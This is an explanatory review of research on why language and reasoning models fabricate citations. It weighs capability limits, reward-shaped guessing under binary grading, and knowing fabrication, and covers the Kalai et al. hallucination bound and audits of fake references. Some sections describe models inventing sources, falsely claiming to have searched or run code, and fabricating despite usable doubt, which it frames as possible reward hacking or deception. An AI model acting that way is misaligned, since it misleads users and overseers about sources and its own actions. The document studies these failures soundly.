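# Why reasoning models fabricate sources: training objectives, capability limits and knowing deception

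## What a fabricated source is and what might cause it

A fabricated source is a citation, link or court-case reference that identifies no existing work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce them regularly. So do reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) describes one model that, while working on a research-level mathematics problem, cited "J. Winkelmann, On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic". The Koras–Russell cubic is a real object in algebraic geometry, and a paper about it might well have such a title, but a search found no such paper. In that study, eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) each attempted 90 problems without internet access, and a search agent then looked for the books, papers and web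 pages they had mentioned. The agent judged 3,492 of 19,864 mentions fake, and 389 of the 720 attempts contained at least one fake.

Researchers use "hallucination" for any plausible false statement that a model presents as true, whatever the cause. Fabricated sources are a kind of hallucination that is unusually easy to check, since a cited work either exists or does not.

### Kinds of fabrication

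In the plainest case, the whole work is invented. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classed 66 of 100 bad references as total fabrications. The detection company GPTZero had found the references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One fabrication cites an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal, with volume and page numbers. Most fakes are less obvious. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fakes that combine real surnames from the field in new ways and add a plausible venue and a title that nearly paraphrases a real one, so that each part looks right in isolation.

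Another 27 of Ansari's 100 mix true and false details. One gives the correct title of a real paper on testing multistep reasoning but omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and names the wrong conference. A reader could still find the paper, so under the definition above this is a corrupted reference, not a fabricated source. Other researchers use different criteria. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, treat a citation as real, with errors, if its title and authors closely match an actual publication. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count a substantial mismatch in the author list as a hallucination even if the title is real. *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter still and requires a single record that matches every essential field.

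A fabricated citation can contain a working link. Linardon and colleagues followed 33 digital object identifiers (the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles) from fabricated citations, and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. *Paper Pilot* (2026) found the same with preprint numbers. Of 135 citations produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 34 were fabricated, and 27 of those had a real preprint number with an invented attribution. One of those numbers belongs to an unrelated bioinformatics paper.

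A reference can also describe a real work accurately and still mislead, because the work does not support the claim it is cited for. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) divides such misrepresentations into nine categories. Checking that the work exists will not catch them, so a reader has to open it.

Finally, a model may claim to have done something it didn't do, such as search the web or run code. Halstead and Westover note that models given tasks beyond their abilities sometimes claim to have completed them, and that in models without visible reasoning it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. A gap in the model's knowledge of the outside world is a weaker explanation for an invented action than for an invented paper, because the session itself contains the evidence of whether the action took place.

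### How developers build a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This objective rewards text for being likely, whether or not it is true. Reference lists follow strict conventions, so a base model learns their format thoroughly. It may reproduce a famous reference exactly because that reference appeared many times in the training data. For a reference that appeared once or never, the model has learned little beyond the format. Kalai and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on the resulting errors.

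Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers train it to give answers that people, or a grading model, rate higher. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, which the model receives when its output passes a program's check or matches a reference answer.

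Few developers publish their full training process. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, with data available for each stage. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through base training, fine-tuning on worked reasoning, preference training, and finally reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, since it had little to learn from them. OpenAI discloses less, but says it trained its o-series reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

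A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and companies often hide it from the user. The model generates it as it does any other text. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that the reasoning a model displays is not necessarily a transcript of its underlying computation.

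Correctness rewards work well for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize a model for inventing a paper partway through its working. Much also depends on how the grader treats abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it.

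### Three explanations

The most familiar explanation is a capability limit, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge, or the means of checking, that a correct answer needs. It cannot recall a suitable paper, has no search tool, and writes the most plausible substitute. Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that if this were the full explanation, fabrication should depend only on how hard a citation is to produce.

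Some evidence fits this explanation. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It fabricated 4 of 68 references (about 6%) on major depression, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied far less. The sample is small, with only six reviews. The difference also doesn't explain why the model, which was asked for at least 20 references, did not stop when it ran out of ones it could recall.

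It is hard to tell what a model lacks when it fabricates a reference. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers, without search, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The share that their software could not match to any record fell from 12.4% to 6.76%. Some of those references may be real works that the databases miss. But the model presumably had the same stored knowledge in both runs, so missing knowledge does not explain all of the low-effort failures. With longer reasoning, the model either recalled more of what it had learned or replaced doubtful references with safer ones.

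Another explanation is that training data and rewards taught the model to answer even when it can't recall a source. As Naboulsi observes, a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it, and checking takes a lot of work. A model can therefore learn to fabricate citations without representing them as false. If this explanation is right, the rate of fabrication should change when developers change what training rewards, even if what the model can recall stays the same.

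The *ResearchMath-14K* results suggest how such a habit might form. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, mentioned 4.9 sources per problem, of which 0.5 were fake. Its 2026 successor, V4-Pro, mentioned 57.8, of which 11.6 were fake. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that newer models learned to cite during training with search tools, where citing retrieved sources earned reward, and kept citing when tested without those tools. This is only a hypothesis, since the generations also differ in size, data and training recipe. In the largest pair of Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the share of sources that were fake fell, though, from 22.2% to 14.7%.

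A model may also learn a fabricated source from its training data. Ansari traced one invented title to the first version of another preprint and infers that a model had learned it there. That is possible, but the evidence would look the same if an author had copied the entry by hand.

The remaining explanation is knowing fabrication, in which the model gives a false output although it has, and can use, information that the output is false or unsupported. Usable information that a title is a guess is enough, even if the model has not established that no such paper exists. If this explanation is right, the information should be detectable in the model at the time of writing. It might appear in the chain of thought, as with some brownie-recipe links in OpenAI's *o1 system card*. It might also appear in the model's answers to separate questioning, or through a probe, a simple classifier trained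 to detect a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. The model must also be able to use the information to abstain or flag its doubt when instructions or incentives favour doing so.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Good calibration would make it possible for a model to fabricate a source knowingly, but would not show that it had done so. To call an answer deceptive, Yu and colleagues also require evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. They note that a false answer does not establish intent, even when the model repeats it or contradicts itself.

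The three explanations answer somewhat different questions, so all three could be true of the Winkelmann reference. Missing knowledge explains why the model didn't give a correct reference, rewards explain why it invented one instead of abstaining, and knowing fabrication concerns what information the model could use as it wrote.

### Two senses of "alignment failure"

Whether fabricated sources are an alignment failure depends on how the term is defined. In the broad sense, alignment fails whenever training produces behaviour that developers did not want. In the narrow sense, it fails when the model knowingly misleads. Knowing fabrication is a failure in both senses, and a pure capability limit is a failure in neither. The reward explanation describes a failure in the broad sense only, because developers wanted sourced answers but their training favoured answers that look sourced. Naboulsi,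 who tests that explanation, explicitly makes no claim of strategic deception.

The narrow sense needs its own measurements. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. When it measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A model can therefore cite fewer non-existent papers because it has learned more real ones, without becoming more honest.

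The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Against a capability limit, developers can add a search tool or more training data. If rewards are to blame, they have to change the grading so that an honest abstention scores better than a bad citation, and have somebody check the citations. If the model fabricates knowingly, it already has the information, so more would not help. Developers then have to detect when its output doesn't match the information it has, and train against this without merely teaching the model to hide it. A remedy for the wrong cause may not work well. Access to sources, for example, does not eliminate hallucinations. Naboulsi cites rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that query a case-law database before answering. Those figures are still compatible with a capability limit, because retrieval can fail to find the right case.

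### The scale of the problem, and what counts leave out

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in scholarly databases, set aside entries that were not academic works, and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some titles always fail such a search, but the failure rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they counted only the excess above that baseline. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend held to December, that comes to 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

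Zhao and colleagues reasonably call the figure conservative, because they tolerate misspellings when matching references, compare only titles, and cover four collections that hold a fraction of the literature. But the figure is a statistical estimate for a population, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular reference is fabricated.

Other methods give very different totals. A study in *The Lancet*, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares with the audit, found 4,046 fabricated citations in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study checked only references with an identifier, which probably explains part of the gap. For NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's list includes about 1% of papers, while Russinovich and colleagues find at least two likely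 hallucinated references in about 5% of papers.

Even a perfect count of fabricated references in published papers would be weak evidence of their cause, because people choose and check what gets published. In experiments reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. The rates in published papers are far lower because many references never came from a model and authors remove some of the fakes. Few of the rest are removed later. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% remained in the journal version. *GhostCite* (2026), a survey of 97 researchers, found that 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. The total can therefore rise because models fabricate more often, or because more authors use the same models and check less.

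The printed entry also doesn't show why the model fabricated it. The article by John Smith and Jane Doe would look the same whether the model had nothing to recall, had learned that a full bibliography scores well, or had usable information that the article was invented. A bibliography doesn't record which model wrote the entry, whether it had a search tool, what the user asked for, or what the chain of thought contained.

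## Facts a model has no way to know

A language model can produce falsehoods just because it lacks knowledge, even if its training data contain no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for base models. The proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is true, and shows that a model whose probabilities make it a poor judge must also write falsehoods.

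### Turning a writer into a judge

Kalai and colleagues consider all plausible statements of some type, such as sentences that give a person's birthday, and divide them into a valid set, V, and a set of errors, E. They write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. For birthdays, |E| is much larger than |V|, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The training text follows a probability distribution p that assigns zero probability to errors. The base model learns an approximation of p, called p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E, or how often the model produces a falsehood when it writes freely.

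The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Each string is equally likely to be a valid one drawn from the training distribution or an error chosen uniformly at random, and the model has to tell which it is. It needs no further training for this, because a language model already assigns a probability to every string. The model p̂ classifies a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of wrong classifications is err_iiv, which would be 1/2 with random guessing.

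The result that connects the two tasks is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The model's error rate is therefore at least twice its rate of wrong verdicts, minus two corrections, |V|/|E| and δ. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the strings it places above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. This is a weak form of calibration, since it compares two totals at a single threshold.

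The proof considers verdicts that are wrong because the model accepted an error, meaning that it gave the error a probability above 1/|E|. The examiner shows each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model can also give a wrong verdict by rejecting a valid string. Suppose such strings make up 10% of the training text. They add 5 percentage points to err_iiv, because the examiner draws from the training text only half the time. A calibrated model must also put about 10% of its own output below the threshold. Valid strings are few, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, which is very little, so nearly all of the 10% must be errors.

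The argument depends on δ being small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually occurs. If δ were well above zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together could lower the penalty. Once training has brought the model to a minimum, no such rescaling can lower it further.

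### Facts that appear once

The lower bound on the error rate depends on err_iiv. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv is low for spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can do no better than chance at judging whether a proposed date is correct. On such questions err_iiv is 1/2, and doubling it gives a minimum error rate close to 1. Across all questions, the error rate is therefore at least roughly the share whose answers never appeared in the training data.

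That share is hard to observe directly, but there is a classic way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to facts in training data. The later paper recovers their result from the Is-It-Valid bound and extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain. It uses the singleton rate, sr, the fraction of training examples whose question has an answer there exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

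err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A model may memorise every singleton perfectly. Singletons enter the formula only because they indicate how many other facts the training data missed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the training data contain 100 million questions with answers, each asking for the title of the paper that starts on a certain page of a certain journal. Of these, 70 million concern papers that come up many times, 10 million concern papers that come up two or three times, and 20 million concern papers that come up once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Suppose also that each question has 10,000 plausible wrong titles and that the model's miscalibration is 1 percentage point. Subtracting the miscalibration, 0.02 points to correct for the number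 of wrong titles, and about 1.5 points to correct for sampling leaves about 17.5%. The base model will give a wrong title at least that often on new questions from the same mix. This bound is close to the best a calibrated model could do, since Kalai and colleagues construct one that, with these numbers, would have an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

The example treats titles as arbitrary, which is only partly true, since a journal and a date narrow down the subject. A more serious problem is its assumption that many papers appear only once in the training data, which Kalai and Vempala themselves doubt. Authors list even their uncited papers on CVs and institutional pages, and several indexes copy the details, so most references probably appear repeatedly in a large training set. If so, there is no statistical reason a base model must invent titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause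 may instead be limited capacity, because the model's parameters also have to store many other kinds of information.

The 2025 paper covers this possibility under "poor models". The training data contain what the model needs, but the model cannot represent it or has not learned it well, so err_iiv stays high and the bound still applies. One of its examples, in which no fact is missing, is the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got 1.

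I. J. Good's estimate therefore probably matters less for references than the model's capacity to retain what it has read. Both are capability limits, but they call for different remedies. A larger model might retain more of the same data. A database would help too, and Kalai and Vempala note that even one built entirely from the training data could do so.

### Why references are hard to recall

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. The dissertation is actually titled "Probabilistic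 and on-line methods in machine learning" and is from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

All three invented titles fit Kalai's field, and ChatGPT named the right university and was off by only one year. The models had evidently learned enough about Kalai and about how computer scientists title their dissertations to write a convincing answer, but not enough to give the right one.

References have a very regular form but arbitrary details. A paper's content doesn't determine its volume number or first page, so the model must either remember them or guess. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The model reproduced titles and first authors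 most easily. It got venues and page numbers right only for much more heavily cited papers, and publication years were unreliable throughout.

Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern among the real references in GPT-4o's psychiatric reviews. The digital object identifier, a nearly meaningless string of characters, was wrong in 38% of the references that had one, while the author list was wrong in 15%.

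A model that has learned only parts of several references can join them into a new one. Niimi asked a model for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases and received "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The journal is real, some of the listed authors are real researchers, and the title begins like that of a real article, but these parts come from different publications.

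Links add a further difficulty because a language model writes from left to right. The beginning of a link is easy, since thousands of links share it. Links in real documents rarely break off halfway, so once the model has written a publisher's address, the most likely continuation is a complete link. The model then has to write an ending, whether or not it has learned the right one. A reasoning model could go back and consider whether the finished link looks genuine, but only if training has given it that habit.

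Writing word by word does not create errors by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of word-by-word predictions, and a perfect predictor would take the ending into account before it began. But real models have limited computation for each word, and Kalai and Vempala accept that this may lead models to start sentences they cannot finish truthfully.

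### What the proof leaves unexplained

The theorem allows a model to make no errors if it is bad at predicting text. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used the calibration term, δ, to answer the objection that a model always answering "I don't know" never states a falsehood. That model puts all its probability on one response that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound falls to zero or below. A model that only recites passages from its training data also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to true statements that it hasn't seen, and δ grows by exactly the missing probability.

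The theorem therefore applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. The chatbots that people use have also gone through post-training, which can change their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. They also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a popular claim, because a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala likewise sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

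The proof explains where false statements come from, but not why they remain after developers have had the chance to train them away. In a small test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Missing knowledge explains why the dates were wrong, but not why the model answered despite the instruction. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to binary grading.

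### Famous works and obscure ones

If missing knowledge contributes to fabrication in practice, models should cite works more accurately when those works appear often in their training data. Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a work appears. Among papers that existed, GPT-4.1's references were more similar to the true ones when the papers had more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word.

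This is good evidence about the details of real papers but weaker evidence about invented ones, which have no citation count and so can't be included in the correlation. The output format may also have encouraged invention. The prompt let the model leave uncertain fields blank, but it required five records per topic with no explanation. Niimi acknowledges in an earlier version, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), that this effectively ruled out "I don't know".

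Narrow topics should be harder for the same reason as obscure works, and some results support this. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of its references in a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, compared with 17% in a general review of the same disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, though, the specialised review had the lower rate, 24% compared with 32%. Each of these reviews had between 17 and 36 references, so the second difference could easily be chance.

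*GhostCite* covers a much larger sample of 331,809 references, which 13 models produced on 40 areas of computer science. The average share that its software could not verify ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. References that a model repeated from one run to the next were mostly famous papers, while the invented ones tended to change. One would expect this pattern if the model remembers the famous papers and guesses the rest anew each time.

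In the same study, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Most of the models finished training before much work from 2025 was available, which surely explains part of the difference. But models also make up the dates on invented references, and they may simply use recent dates more often, perhaps because users usually want recent work.

Differences between models are harder to attribute to knowledge. In *GhostCite*, the invalid rate was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 51% for GPT-5 and 80% for Grok 4 Fast. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found an even wider range for models without web search, from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models in that study released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference and only 31.8% were correct in every field. Some of the spread must come from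 how much each model has retained, especially for the small ones. But it would be surprising if GPT-5 had been trained on, or had retained, so much less computer science than DeepSeek-V3.1. The models probably also differ in how readily they output a reference they have only partly retained.

In the biomedical study, the models rarely reproduced parts of the fabricated references already circulating in published papers, and usually made up different ones. Copying is therefore unlikely to be a common cause of fabrication, even if it explains an occasional case.

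### When the model can search

A search tool supplies much of the knowledge that a model lacks, so comparing a model's performance with and without one tests the capability explanation. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, web search cut the hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 roughly in half, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. GPT-5.2, with search and extended reasoning, also hallucinated in about 30% of cases.

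*GhostCite* found no consistent benefit when it enabled search and prompted its models to reason step by step. The two results need not conflict, because a model with search access can still write references from memory.

*HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference fails or if the source does not support what the model wrote. Having nothing to cite may explain why a model invents a source, but it does not explain why a model misreports a real one, whose text it could usually access.

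Most documented failures of legal research tools involve real sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports hallucination rates of 17 to 33% for three commercial products that search a legal database before answering. The researchers put just over 200 questions to the products in the spring of 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates don't measure how often the tools invented cases.

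In one answer, Westlaw's tool described the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, with a real case that a different judge had decided.

The *Robers* judgment was in the database, so missing facts do not explain the error, but a lack of skill might. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools confused a party's argument with the court's decision, or relied on rulings that a higher court had overturned. Often the problem began earlier, when retrieval selected documents with similar wording that did not answer the question. These are also capability limits, but adding documents would not remove them. Retrieval did help, since GPT-4, which had no database, did worse than all three products.

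The lower figure of 17% makes Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was. The tool gave incomplete answers, meaning refusals or answers without citations, to more than 60% of the questions, and close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All these figures are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

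Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, studied more recent systems and only sources that exist. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search-equipped models and retrieved the pages that the models cited. Another language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of human annotators, compared each page with the sentence that cited it. The sentence did not faithfully reflect the page in 30.6% of 761,495 citations. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-5's rate was 42.3%, although it was better than most at choosing suitable kinds of sources. The distortions were seldom slight, since most sentences had either full support from the page or almost none.

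Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. A model may have taken a statement from one page and linked to another, or it may have received an excerpt that differs from the page the researchers later retrieved. Seo and colleagues attribute 88 to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers, and suspect the providers' search systems more than the models. But providers also train their models differently, and a comparison between providers cannot separate the effects of search from those of training.

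Search does not eliminate invented sources either. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten search-equipped systems released in 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no record of it. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed. The rate was 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.3% for the deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. The rate for OpenAI's deep research system was 3.5%, so long reports need not contain many invented links.

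A search index is always slightly out of date, so a model that copies links from its search results should occasionally cite a page that has since disappeared, as the Claude models did. For four of the OpenAI models, however, the archive had never recorded any of the dead links. Rao and colleagues say only that this is consistent with links that did not come from search results. Each of these models produced only about 18 to 35 dead links, so the evidence is thin. If this interpretation is right, the models could search for real links but still wrote some from memory.

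Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of non-working links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that a large part of the problem was that the models had no way to check links, although the procedure also prompted them to check, which they might not have done on their own. The smaller GPT-5-nano did much worse with the same tool. It ran the checks but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still did not work.

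## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. If a model could detect that it was guessing, it could abstain even without knowing the answer; otherwise, it could not tell which questions to decline. If it can detect this and still invents an answer, missing knowledge is at most part of the explanation.

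### Measuring what a model can detect

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, or whether the answer it just gave is true. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In a refinement called semantic entropy, they first group the answers by meaning, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same answer. A third method is to train a probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right.

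Each method produces a score that should be well calibrated and should also discriminate, meaning that right answers should score higher than wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

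Counting abstentions would not work as well, because how often a model abstains depends on its instructions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses prompts that range from telling the model to answer only if it is confident to telling it to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

### Early tests of self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions on tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then asked each model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. The judgments improved with model size, but they were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

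The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing several candidates is evidently easier than recognising that none of them is right, and a model that can recall no suitable paper has to do the latter in order to abstain.

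Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.86. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on programming tasks and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its predictions also changed sensibly with new information. It gave itself an 18% chance of correctly answering a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78% chance when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

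Such a predictor might only have learned which questions are hard for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models of equal size with different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average prediction was higher for the questions it alone got right than for those only the other got right, but only by about 6 percentage points (46% compared with 41% for one model, and 48% compared with 41% for the other). The predictions therefore reflected some of what the particular model knew, but most of the predictor's success could come from general difficulty. Predicting general difficulty would still help a model decide when to abstain, since obscure papers are hard for every model.

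Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy this information. Models that Kadavath and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by the same factor largely corrected this on three tests. The models had become overconfident overall, but their probabilities still largely reflected which answers were more doubtful. The researchers warn that this simple correction might not be enough after heavier reinforcement learning, and today's reasoning models have had far more of it.

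### Asking a model who wrote the paper

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to references. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title. They found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 59.6% of ChatGPT's. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles by hand, and each agreed with the search results on at least 99.

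The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without giving it any outside source. They asked directly whether the paper existed, and repeated the question ten times. They also tested this indirectly by asking who the authors were in three separate sessions and measuring how far the three lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare the details. A model that remembers a paper should name the same authors each time, while a model that invented the title also has to invent the authors, and will probably give different names each time.

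Both methods worked well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best direct question and 0.878 for the question about authors. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking whether the paper existed. Neither method was effective for the smaller Llama models. *GhostCite* later found, similarly, that invented references tended to change from one run to the next.

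Some fabricated titles pass the test because they suggest an author. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also wrongly flags real titles when a model remembers the title but not its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that part of the problem lies in how models generate text, since the same model can often recognise its own inventions afterwards. This is a good argument against explaining fabrication purely as a capability limit, at least for GPT-4. But it doesn't show that the model had the information in usable form while it was writing the title. Someone has to compare separate sessions to see that the author lists disagree, and a model writing a single bibliography doesn't do that. A reasoning model could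 question itself in its chain of thought, but its second answer would follow the first in the same text and might just repeat it.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it has available as it writes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

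Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and as unknown if every answer was wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. In the models' middle layers, they found features that were active almost exclusively on known names and others that were active almost exclusively on unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the "unknown" features responded to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", and a made-up film, "20 Angry Men".

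These features also influenced whether the model answered. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined to answer some of them. When they increased the "unknown" feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a made-up basketball player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

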